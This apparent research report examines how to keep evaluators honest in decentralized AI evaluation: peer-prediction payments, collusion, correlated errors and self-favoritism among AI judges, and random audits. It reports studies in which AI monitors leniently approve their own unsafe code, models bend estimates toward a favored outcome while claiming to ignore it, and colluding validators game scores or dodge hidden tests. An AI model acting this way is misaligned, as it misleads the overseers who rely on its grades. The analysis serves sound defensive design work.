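Cues such as length are the greater danger because evaluators can report them without doing the work of grading. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove a limit on payment rules that use only the participants' reports and need no advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. For every such rule, there is a situation in which all participants would be better off, counting both payment and effort, reporting an irrelevant cue that takes no effort to observe than grading honestly.

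Suppose long answers are as common as good ones, and the graders' observations of length are related in the same way as their observations of quality. Reporting length then earns the same payments as reporting quality, but quality takes more effort to judge. The theorem implies that honesty loses whenever a cue like length pays well enough, not that it always loses. The designer can't tell from the reports whether this has happened.

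Gao and colleagues then suppose the designer can occasionally consult a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant in a class where students grade one another. The designer can use these spot checks alongside peer prediction, or drop peer prediction and pay a flat fee for every report that isn't checked.

In the running example, suppose that grading an answer costs 0.03 and that the trusted evaluator is always right. The network pays for checked answers by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, with the trusted evaluator as the partner. An honest grader earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked answer, while a grader who goes by length earns 0. If the network checks a share p of answers and pays a flat fee for the rest, honest grading pays when 0.3 × p is more than 0.03. The network therefore has to check just over 10 percent of answers.

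If unchecked answers pay by peer prediction instead, the averages are:

- Everyone grades honestly: 0.3 × p + 0.18 × (1 − p) − 0.03
- Everyone goes by length: 0.5 × (1 − p)

With peer payments, honesty pays more than coordination only if the network checks over 56 percent of the answers, because these payments reward the coordination that the checks are meant to discourage. A flat fee also lets each grader decide whether to be honest without guessing what the others will do.

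Gao and colleagues prove that spot checks with a flat fee never need more checking than spot checks with peer prediction. The proof applies when reporting the cue would pay better than honesty if grading took no effort and there were no checks. Under natural conditions, this was true of every peer-prediction rule that they knew of. They assume that the designer doesn't care about the total payout, which suits course grades or points better than tokens that people can sell.

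### An experiment with paid workers

People do not always find the most profitable equilibrium, so experiments are useful. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment that Gao ran with other collaborators in 2014 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants received a signal and had to report it. Some earned peer prediction payments and others a flat fee.

Participants paid a flat fee told the truth more often. Kong and colleagues point out that reporting the signal took little effort, so the experiment could not show whether peer prediction makes people work harder. The participants also saw only the payoffs, whereas a real survey would probably tell them that honesty was a good strategy. Other experiments have found mostly truthful reports under peer prediction. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that in one of these, participants had too many possible answers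 to coordinate easily.

### Agreeing before or after seeing the work

Jurca and Faltings prove that if participants tell one another what they will report, no payment rule can make honesty pay strictly more for each of them. Suppose a grader knows that two of the other three will say "good". With no uncertainty about the others' reports, the grader's pay depends only on its own, so the same report pays best whether the grader thought the answer was good or bad.

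A designer has more options if graders can make a plan only before they see the work. One of Jurca and Faltings' schemes uses four reports and pays a grader if exactly two of the other three agree with it. If all four agree, each grader earns only a tiny amount. In the running example, with a payment of 1 for either label, honest graders earn 0.33 per answer on average. A lone grader who reversed its labels would earn 0.15, and four who always said "good" would earn almost nothing.

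The four could plan for three of them to say "good" and one to say "bad". The three would earn 1 each and the fourth nothing. Without a share of the others' pay, the fourth would rather say "good" too and collect the tiny amount, so the plan fails. But if the three share their earnings, all four get 0.75 each, more than twice what each would earn by reporting honestly. One person who owns all four accounts doesn't need to arrange the sharing. According to Jurca and Faltings, no rule can stop a coalition of all the participants if they can pay one another.

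### How large does a coalition have to be?

Jurca and Faltings also consider coalitions that leave out some honest participants. If more than half of the participants collude, no payment rule can make honesty the best choice for each colluder regardless of what the other colluders report. For a single owner of many accounts, they instead aim to make the accounts' total pay highest when all of them report honestly. In theory, a rule can achieve this even if the owner controls every account but one.

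Such protection can be very expensive. In simulations of 5,000 random settings, resisting colluders who could not pay one another cost almost nothing extra until they made up about a third of the participants, after which the cost rose exponentially. When a single owner controlled the colluding accounts, payments were considerably higher and rose exponentially once the owner held more than half the accounts. The designer also has to know how large a coalition to expect.

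*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact size at which a coalition begins to profit under a version of the original peer prediction method. In one example, 100 participants each observe "high" or "low", and "high" is twice as common. Under the example's payments, honest reporting earns 0.627 on average. Members of a group of 28 that always reports "high" average 0.629 each, but members of a group of 27 average 0.625. This assumes that members judge the plan by their average pay. If they reject any plan that would cost them money after some observations, the coalition must be at least as large.

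The honest participants' accuracy matters too. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) proves that Correlated Agreement can still reward honesty when just under half the participants are adversaries who may report anything, if the rest are as accurate as possible. If honest graders are right only 80 percent of the time, and the adversaries know every answer and report the opposite, the paper's formula gives a lower limit of 37.5 percent adversaries.

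### Would these rules work in a staked network?

Most of these results let the designer pay each participant separately, but Bittensor divides a fixed pot among a subnet's validators. This can make collusion profitable for a smaller group. Suppose ten validators with equal stakes receive shares of the pot in proportion to their average scores under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, with partners drawn at random. Four of them secretly base their reports on length.

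| | Average score of each colluder | Average score of each honest validator | Colluders' share of the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are honest | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four go by length | 0.167 | 0.10 | 53% |

The four colluding validators score lower than they would by reporting honestly, so they would lose money if the network paid each validator separately. But they reduce the honest validators' scores even more, so their share of the pot rises from 40 to 53 percent.

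An owner with 40 percent of the stake could get the same result alone by splitting it among four accounts. With only one account, the owner would have no accomplice to match. Drawing partners in proportion to stake would not prevent this, since the four accounts together hold as much stake as the single account did. Peer prediction could therefore bring back the incentive to open extra accounts, which stake-weighted voting was meant to remove.

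*Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (2013) gives a collusion-resistant rule for dividing a fixed reward among n people. Each person's share depends on the grades they receive from the others and on a score for how well they predict others' grades. The proof of collusion resistance requires the prediction score to have a weight α greater than M(n − 1)/2, where M is the top grade. With ten people and a top grade of 10, α must exceed 45, so the grades people receive can determine less than a tenth of the largest possible share. This would be a poor way to pay miners, because hardly any of the money would depend on their work.

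Unequal stakes create another problem. If the network draws partners in proportion to stake, a validator with 60 percent of the stake will usually be everyone else's partner. The others then earn most by predicting that validator's reports, including any bias towards its own miner. Drawing all validators with equal probability would reduce its influence, but the validator could regain it by opening more accounts.

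Validators also have time to talk. Han and colleagues assume that participants can't confer after seeing the work, and give the example of a website that allows 30 seconds for an answer. Bittensor's validators have over an hour in each round, and commit-reveal doesn't stop them from sharing scores privately. If they do, Jurca and Faltings' result about sharing reports applies.

Repeated rounds can replace payments between colluders. In the scheme with four reports, the colluders could take turns saying "bad", so each would earn 1 in three rounds out of four, or 0.75 on average. A member who broke the agreement would gain a tiny amount once and risk losing the higher income in every later round. Bittensor runs about 20 rounds a day, so colluders there would have many chances to punish one another.

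### When someone profits from the grade itself

Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude outside gains. Their theory does not cover, for instance, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. It also does not cover a validator that secretly owns a miner.

The loss from favoritism can be small. Suppose C's miner supplies 10 percent of the answers. C calls all of them good, grades the rest honestly, and has an honest partner. C's average pay under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule falls from 0.18 to 0.162, so it gives up a tenth of its grading income and keeps everything its miner gains.

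Jurca and Faltings allow for outside gains by setting a margin, the minimum by which an honest report must pay more than a false one. In the plumber example the margin is $1, and an honest review costs about $1.40. To deter a customer who would gain $50 from a false review, the designer must multiply all the payments by 50, so each honest review costs about $70. The designer must offer these payments to everyone, because it doesn't know who has the outside interest. A Bittensor subnet has little room for such an increase, since its owner can raise the validators' share of the pay only from 41 to 50 percent.

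Sometimes the person who profits from a measurement also controls what is measured. In *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026) study landowners who are paid for the carbon stored in their soil. A landowner can dry the soil before the measurement, which makes most sensor models report too much carbon without anyone altering the reports. Song and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the reports can detect and deter this if the models respond to drying by different amounts. The rule cannot detect it if they all respond equally, because the reports are then the same as they would be for soil with more carbon.

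A test of the method used eight models and 37,280 European soil measurements. Under simulated drying, ordinary ways of combining the reports credited up to 57 percent too much carbon, while the method's estimate stayed close to the correct value. The method was less accurate than the ordinary ones when the landowner was honest, and its guarantee assumes that the reporters don't collude.

A miner that pads its answers to please automated graders is in a similar position to the landowner. If padding raises every validator's score by the same amount, comparing the scores will not reveal it. Validators that use different tests are more likely to notice the padding, but they will also disagree more often about honest work, and Yuma Consensus reduces their pay for disagreeing.

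## Do AI judges stay independent when their scores are pooled?

AI judges often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. A vote among them is therefore weaker evidence than a vote among the same number of independent judges. Their mistakes can overlap even when no judge has an interest in the result.

### Why pool judgments?

AI models produce more work than people can read, and some of it is too hard for them to check. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise such work, and many of its methods combine several fallible judgments. A developer may have a panel of models vote on each answer, or average the ratings of several people. In a judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers and one or more judges decide between them. Developers also use these judgments to train new models, which can then learn whatever mistakes the judges share.

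The argument for pooling goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time. Their majority is wrong only about 6 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but it is no more accurate than a single judge if they always err together.

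Judges on real panels share some errors and make others independently. Suppose one question in ten leads every judge to the same wrong answer, and independent errors on the other questions bring each judge's total error rate to 20 percent. A majority vote of five judges is then wrong 11 percent of the time, and even a vote of a thousand would be wrong 10 percent of the time. Debate has a similar weakness, because judges may never hear about an error that neither debater notices.

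Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the example with trick questions, ρ is 0.44, so the five judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

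*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the match rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

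Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and architectures.

They then used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the others. Suppose this judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 70 correctly, 65 of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of these, the weaker model scores 74. An equally accurate model from the judge's own company might give the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the 15 and score 77. A stronger model would lose points wherever it was right and the judge was wrong.

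Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. This can happen even when the judge doesn't know who wrote an answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right on 72 percent of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

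The best single judge did almost as well as the panel in this test and better in two others. The panel can still be useful because the average judge was right only about 68 percent of the time and a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. Kohli's figures may also exaggerate the errors, because people disagreed considerably on many of the questions and a model that sided with a large minority still counted as wrong. But the panel was also worth only about two judges in a separate test of choosing the better of two responses. By the same measure, Kohli puts human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people also share errors, but less than these models do.

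Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave several panels the same 400 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better:

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
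| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All six leading models and five small judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The first panel's majority did worse than its average judge partly because ties counted as wrong. The three leading models from different companies gained only about one point by voting, though their majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. Some of their shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all disagree with the key wherever it is wrong.

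The table also shows why the effective number of judges is a poor target by itself. Adding small models to the six leading ones doubled that number and raised the majority's accuracy slightly, but the three-model panel was still more accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71 percent, against 68 percent for the three leading models. Mixing different models can therefore help, but not if the added judges are much worse.

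AI judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. They gave three ordinary language models 84 items on which Jev had made some of its most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's answer 96 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may reflect grading conventions that the human raters knew and the models did not.

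Asking one model several times is unlikely to help much. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated. They also found that structured debate could change many verdicts, but that without detailed logs nobody could tell whether the arguments caused the changes.

### A test for dependence among judges

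Two models may fail together simply because a question is hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM*, correct for this by using the other models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty. They then calculate how often each model should fail at that difficulty and average the following quantity over all questions:

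a × (YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

Yᵢ is 1 if model i gets the question wrong and 0 if it gets it right, pᵢ is its expected chance of getting it wrong, and a is the share of other models that get it right. Suppose a is 0.9 and pᵢ and pⱼ are both 0.1. If models i and j fail independently, both should fail 1 percent of the time. When both fail, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.89, to the total. Otherwise it subtracts 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. A second measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, adjusted for how popular that option is among the other models.

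Kuai and colleagues applied both measures to 18 models from six families. They found significant dependence within families and between some families, including among recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three of the models served as judges. The more a judge's failures resembled those of the model it graded, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation was about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions and 0.45 on mathematics problems. This association is based on only three judges and does not explain why the failures are similar.

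Giving less weight to dependent judges raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7 to 88.2 percent. But weighting judges by accuracy alone raised it to 88.1 percent, so measuring dependence added almost nothing in this test.

### Why a shared error is not collusion

Judges with the same blind spot may approve the same bad answer without colluding. They have made no agreement and gain nothing from the mistake, but their votes may look the same as a cartel's. A test like Kuai and colleagues' can show that judges fail together more often than expected, but it can't distinguish a secret agreement from similar training.

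Sealing votes or penalizing liars can deter collusion, but it does not remove a blind spot the judges share. The network also needs a judge that makes different mistakes, or some answers it can check independently.

In Bittensor, validators that use the same AI model to grade summaries would probably submit similar scores without copying each other or communicating. Yuma Consensus would pay them for agreeing, and miners would have only one model to fool. A dishonest validator could also choose whichever AI judge favored its own miner's style.

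### Do AI judges favor their own work?

Some AI judges favor their own answers, but the effect varies by model and is hard to separate from real differences in quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores. Two older Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges favored answers from their own model or model family in most of the combinations it tested.

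*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own work too high, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored theirs too low. Removing the names of the models that wrote the work reduced these errors by about a quarter on average but did not reverse any of them. Gemini and Grok were also generous to several other models, and Claude was as strict with GPT-5.1 as with itself, so much of the difference may reflect how generously each model grades in general rather than bias about its own work.

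Pooling helps when the judges favor different models. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, used one judge each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On the harder questions, judges favored their own company's models by only about 0.03 points, and averaging the three judges reduced this to about 0.01. The method compares judges with one another, so it cannot detect a preference that all three share, such as one for phrasing typical of AI models.

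Models can also become more lenient when an action appears in the conversation as their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for this effect. The models rated actions either in a new conversation or just after taking them, in the same reply or the next one.

In a coding test, a model rating code in a new conversation scored working code above failing code 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the model rated its own code in its next reply, and to 89 percent when it did so in the same reply. In another test, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Telling a model outright that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

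Khullar and colleagues call these "collusion-like failures", because a monitor approves its own bad work much as a dishonest accomplice would. They consider it very unlikely that these models were scheming. They suggest simply having the monitor rate the action in a new conversation. But developers may not notice that this is needed, because they often test monitors on work the monitor didn't produce, where the bias was often weak or absent.

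### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

If judges can't reliably recognize a good answer, a developer might score answers without asking them for a verdict. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) does this by adapting the peer prediction payment rules from the previous section to language models. Its method scores one model's answer by how much it helps a separate model predict another participant's answer to the same question.

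Suppose Ann and Ben are two models answering a question, and a third model is the scorer. The scorer first estimates the probability of Ben's answer without any help. It then reads Ann's answer and estimates the probability again. Ann's score is

log P(Ben's answer, given Ann's answer) − log P(Ben's answer)

If Ann's answer raises the probability from 10 to 40 percent, her score is the natural log of 4, about 1.4. If it lowers the probability to 5 percent, her score is about −0.7. The participants take turns in both roles, and their scores add up over all pairs and scorers. Unlike a rule that counts matching labels, this one works on long written answers, including the reasoning.

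The rule assumes that good answers help predict other answers. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who doesn't is less able to predict the right solution.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues take their main theorem from earlier work by Schoenebeck and Yu. It assumes that all participants and scorers share the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Under that assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. This is because the score measures, on average, how much information one answer carries about another, and distorting an answer can't add information.

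In the theorem, an honest answer is the one a model privately reached, whether or not it is correct. Two models with the same misconception can therefore predict each other well and both earn high scores. The rule gives models no reason to hide what they think, but it doesn't correct errors they share.

Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, and their second theorem relaxes it. Participants and scorers may have different beliefs if these are independent draws from the same population and do not differ too much. With enough of both, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a lone liar can expect to gain at most a small amount ε. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of scorers each to be at least

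(16 × V / ε) × log(V / ε + K / δ)

where V limits how much beliefs can vary, K is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With V = 2, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many scorers. The rule may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't promise it. A pool containing several close relatives from one developer would also strain the assumption of independent draws.

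### Training with a very small scorer

In practice, Qiu and colleagues obtained useful results with four participants and one scorer. The participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one had instructions to deceive. The scorer had only 135 million parameters. The researchers asked 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

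They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Peer prediction's advantage over ordinary judges depends on how much larger the participants are than the judge. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times as large as an ordinary judge, its scores identified them less reliably than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the scorer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer from one participant does more damage to a weak scorer's predictions, because a weak scorer has to rely on that answer while a strong one can work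 out much of the solution itself.

Direct judging can also outperform peer prediction. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter judge's scores had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness, while scores from peer prediction with a scorer of the same size had a correlation of −0.16. A developer with a capable and trustworthy judge should therefore probably use it directly.

The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious limitation for a network that needs help with subjective work, because answers are easiest to check in mathematics.

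### What happened when several participants deceived

Both theorems cover only a participant that lies alone. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address collusion, but they offer some initial tests in an appendix. They varied the number of deceptive models among four participants and used two scorers:

| Deceptive participants | 7-billion-parameter scorer | 0.36-billion-parameter scorer |
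|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest models score higher | Honest models score higher |
| 2 of 4 | Deceptive models score higher | Honest models score higher |
| 3 of 4 | Deceptive models score higher | Mixed results |

With the larger scorer, a participant could raise its score by switching from honesty to deception once half the participants were deceptive. The smaller scorer did better. Even with three deceivers, switching would on the whole have lowered a participant's score. But this is again the gain from one participant changing its behavior while the others stay the same, whereas the members of a cartel decide together.

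The tests are also milder than real collusion, because the deceptive models followed instructions to mislead but did not coordinate their answers to raise their scores. Suppose two of four participants agree to include an odd phrase that the scorer would otherwise expect only once in 1,000 answers. If seeing one colluder's answer raises the probability of the other's to one half, each earns log 500, or about 6.2, from the other. Using the earlier figures, the two honest participants earn only 1.4 each from one another. If the phrase and the honest answers don't help the scorer predict each other, the colluders easily outscore the honest participants.

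The phrase plays the same role as answer length did in the previous section, and these theorems do not cover such cues either.

### What would count as a financial interest for a model?

An AI judge normally owns nothing, but its operator may own a miner or its tokens. The operator can then bias the result even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. An operator that runs the judge ten times and submits the highest score will report about 0.68 on average, although the judge's average is 0.6. The operator can also choose the judge's instructions or replace the judge.

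There appears to be no published test in which an AI judge knew that its operator would profit from a grade. The closest experiment is in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). A user asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate, so an unbiased model's estimates should have fallen on the good side half the time.

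Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 percent. In a version closer to an operator's interest, the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favored the user, though less strongly. They often wrote that they were ignoring the bet while revising the estimate until it reached the favored side, so reading their reasoning would not reliably expose the bias. The models were making estimates, not grading another participant's work, but a validator's AI judge also produces numbers that are hard to verify.

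AI judges may also favor models made by their own developer. In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that were all written by one model but labeled as coming from different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. In a similar test with false labels, *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found only small average score increases for ChatGPT and Claude, and a median change of zero for both.

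Hiding which model wrote each answer may remove much of this bias. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories on seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated stories about their own company more favorably. But when models from the seven companies graded the responses without being told who had written them, Finke and Casper found no partiality. Hiding names would not stop a judge from rewarding mistakes it shares with related models, or an operator from favoring answers it knows are its own.

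A shared training reward could also act like a financial interest. If a developer rewards several judges for agreeing, training should favor whatever makes them agree, just as payment does for Bittensor's validators. No published experiment appears to have rewarded a panel of judges for approving one another's work. Hossain and colleagues did train three small models as judges with the same reinforcement learning method, and the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. But the training raised their average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so it may have been too weak to show what a strong shared reward would do.

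## Do random checks and independent pay keep evaluators honest?

Random checks can make false scores unprofitable if someone outside the group of evaluators can tell a false score from an honest one. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors reported far more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them and other inspectors remeasured some of their readings. Recent designs for decentralized AI evaluation use parts of this arrangement but still mostly treat agreement with the majority as honesty.

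### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an evaluator gains g from a false score, after subtracting any ordinary rewards it loses. The network catches it with probability p and takes a penalty F. The false score brings no profit on average if p × F is at least g, so the penalty must satisfy

F ≥ g / p

If an evaluator gains 5 from each false score and the network checks 2 percent of scores, the penalty must be at least 250 to deter cheating. The penalty must also be at least 250 for an evaluator that keeps cheating until the network catches and expels it, because it gives an average of 50 false scores and earns 250 from them.

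The network can't fine an evaluator more than the evaluator has locked up. With a stake of 1,000, the network needs to check only 0.5 percent of scores. But if delegators own 95 percent of that stake and bear their share of the penalty, the evaluator itself can lose only 50, so the network has to check 10 percent.

Slow checks also require a larger stake. An evaluator with a stake of 250 might give 100 false scores before the first results come back. It would earn 500 and have an 87 percent chance of losing its stake, an expected loss of 217. Deterring this would require a stake of about 577.

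Checks can also be wrong. If a check flags a false score with probability d and an honest one with probability e, lying adds only p × (d − e) × F to the expected penalty. The condition becomes

F ≥ g / (p × (d − e))

With d at 80 percent and e at 20 percent, the penalty rises from 250 to 417. Honest evaluators would then lose about 1.7 per score to mistaken penalties, which their pay would have to cover.

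No penalty works when d and e are equal. This was the problem with validator C, which gained about 5 alpha a round by scoring its own miner at 0.2 when it believed 0.15 was right. B had honestly given the same miner 0.2, so a recheck could not show that C's score was false.

### Hidden tests

In 2024, Opentensor suggested countering collusion among validators, miners and subnet owners by secretly including outputs of known quality among those being graded. These tests could expose a group whose members all give the same false score. Comparing the members' scores with one another would not expose them, because the scores would match.

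But evaluators may learn to recognize the tests. If they spot nine in ten, a test rate of 2 percent is effectively 0.2 percent, and the penalty in the example rises to 2,500. The network therefore needs a steady supply of new tests, and whoever writes them could sell the answers.

A validator that owns a miner can evade the tests more easily, because it only has to recognize its own miner's work, and Bittensor's validators know whose answers they are grading. Validator C could favor its own miner, Y, while grading every other miner honestly and passing all the tests planted among their answers. A test would catch C only if the planted answer appeared to come from Y.

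Some work, such as summarizing, has no known answer to test against. A network could plant a summary that gets the main facts wrong and penalize any validator that scores it highly. This would catch validators that don't read the summaries, but it could not determine whether an ordinary summary deserves a score of 0.15 or 0.2.

Evaluators can't recognize which scores will be rechecked if the network picks a random sample after they submit. But this requires a second grader, and a reason to trust that grader more than the first.

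### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors known for leniency can win more business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants and changed the audits there in four ways:

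- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Other plants paid 24,000 on average, which was less than the estimated cost of a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

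Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the other plants. This showed how often auditors misreported under each system:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

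"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of dust readings exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent did.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the reformed plants than at the others. The reform therefore changed how these firms behaved, and the result doesn't depend on more honest firms having joined the new system.

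About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

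The experiment combined all four measures, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring them business. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when audits were reasonably likely.

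In terms of the audit condition, the reform probably worked more by reducing g than by raising F. Auditors could no longer win future work by pleasing a plant, while the accuracy scheme put at most 17,500 rupees per audit at stake. The regulator could also withdraw a dishonest auditor's certification, although the experiment did not set this penalty.

### What a staked network could copy

That threat of losing certification is hard to reproduce in a staked network. The Gujarat auditors were known firms with qualified staff, and only 42 of them took part in the first year. An anonymous validator that loses one account can open another, so the risk of losing its stake has to deter it the way the risk of losing future income deters a certified firm.

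Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over time if the recheckers began colluding with the auditors. A network that drew its recheckers from the same anonymous validators would face this risk from the start.

Bittensor already has one of the four measures, independent pay, because validators' pay comes from a common pool and not from the miners they grade. But this does little when the validator and the miner have the same owner. C still collects Y's pay, even though C's dividends do not come from Y. Random assignment would do more, since C could favor Y only when the network assigned it Y's work.

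How well random assignment works depends on the size of the panel and of the cartel. If the network draws each seat separately in proportion to stake, the cartel has these chances of holding a majority:

| Cartel's share of stake | 1 seat | 5 seats | 21 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 83% |

Larger panels protect against a minority cartel but help a majority cartel. A cartel with 30 percent of the stake would never hold a majority if every validator graded every miner, as Bittensor allows. Random panels reduce the work of grading and stop validators from choosing whom they grade, but they occasionally give a minority cartel control of a panel.

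### PolyLink: losing stake for distance from the median

*PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which people's own computers run language models for paying users. A random committee of staked validators scores the answers. The median becomes the official score, and any validator whose score differs from it by more than a set threshold loses part of its stake.

The security proof assumes that fewer than a third of validators are dishonest. The honest majority then keeps the median near the truth, and a validator that keeps giving scores outside the threshold eventually loses its whole stake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice. The proof also does not cover false scores within the threshold, because validators lose no stake for them.

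The election rule gives every eligible validator the same chance of a seat, and the median counts each seat equally. An owner could therefore gain votes by splitting its stake among several accounts, as long as each had enough to qualify.

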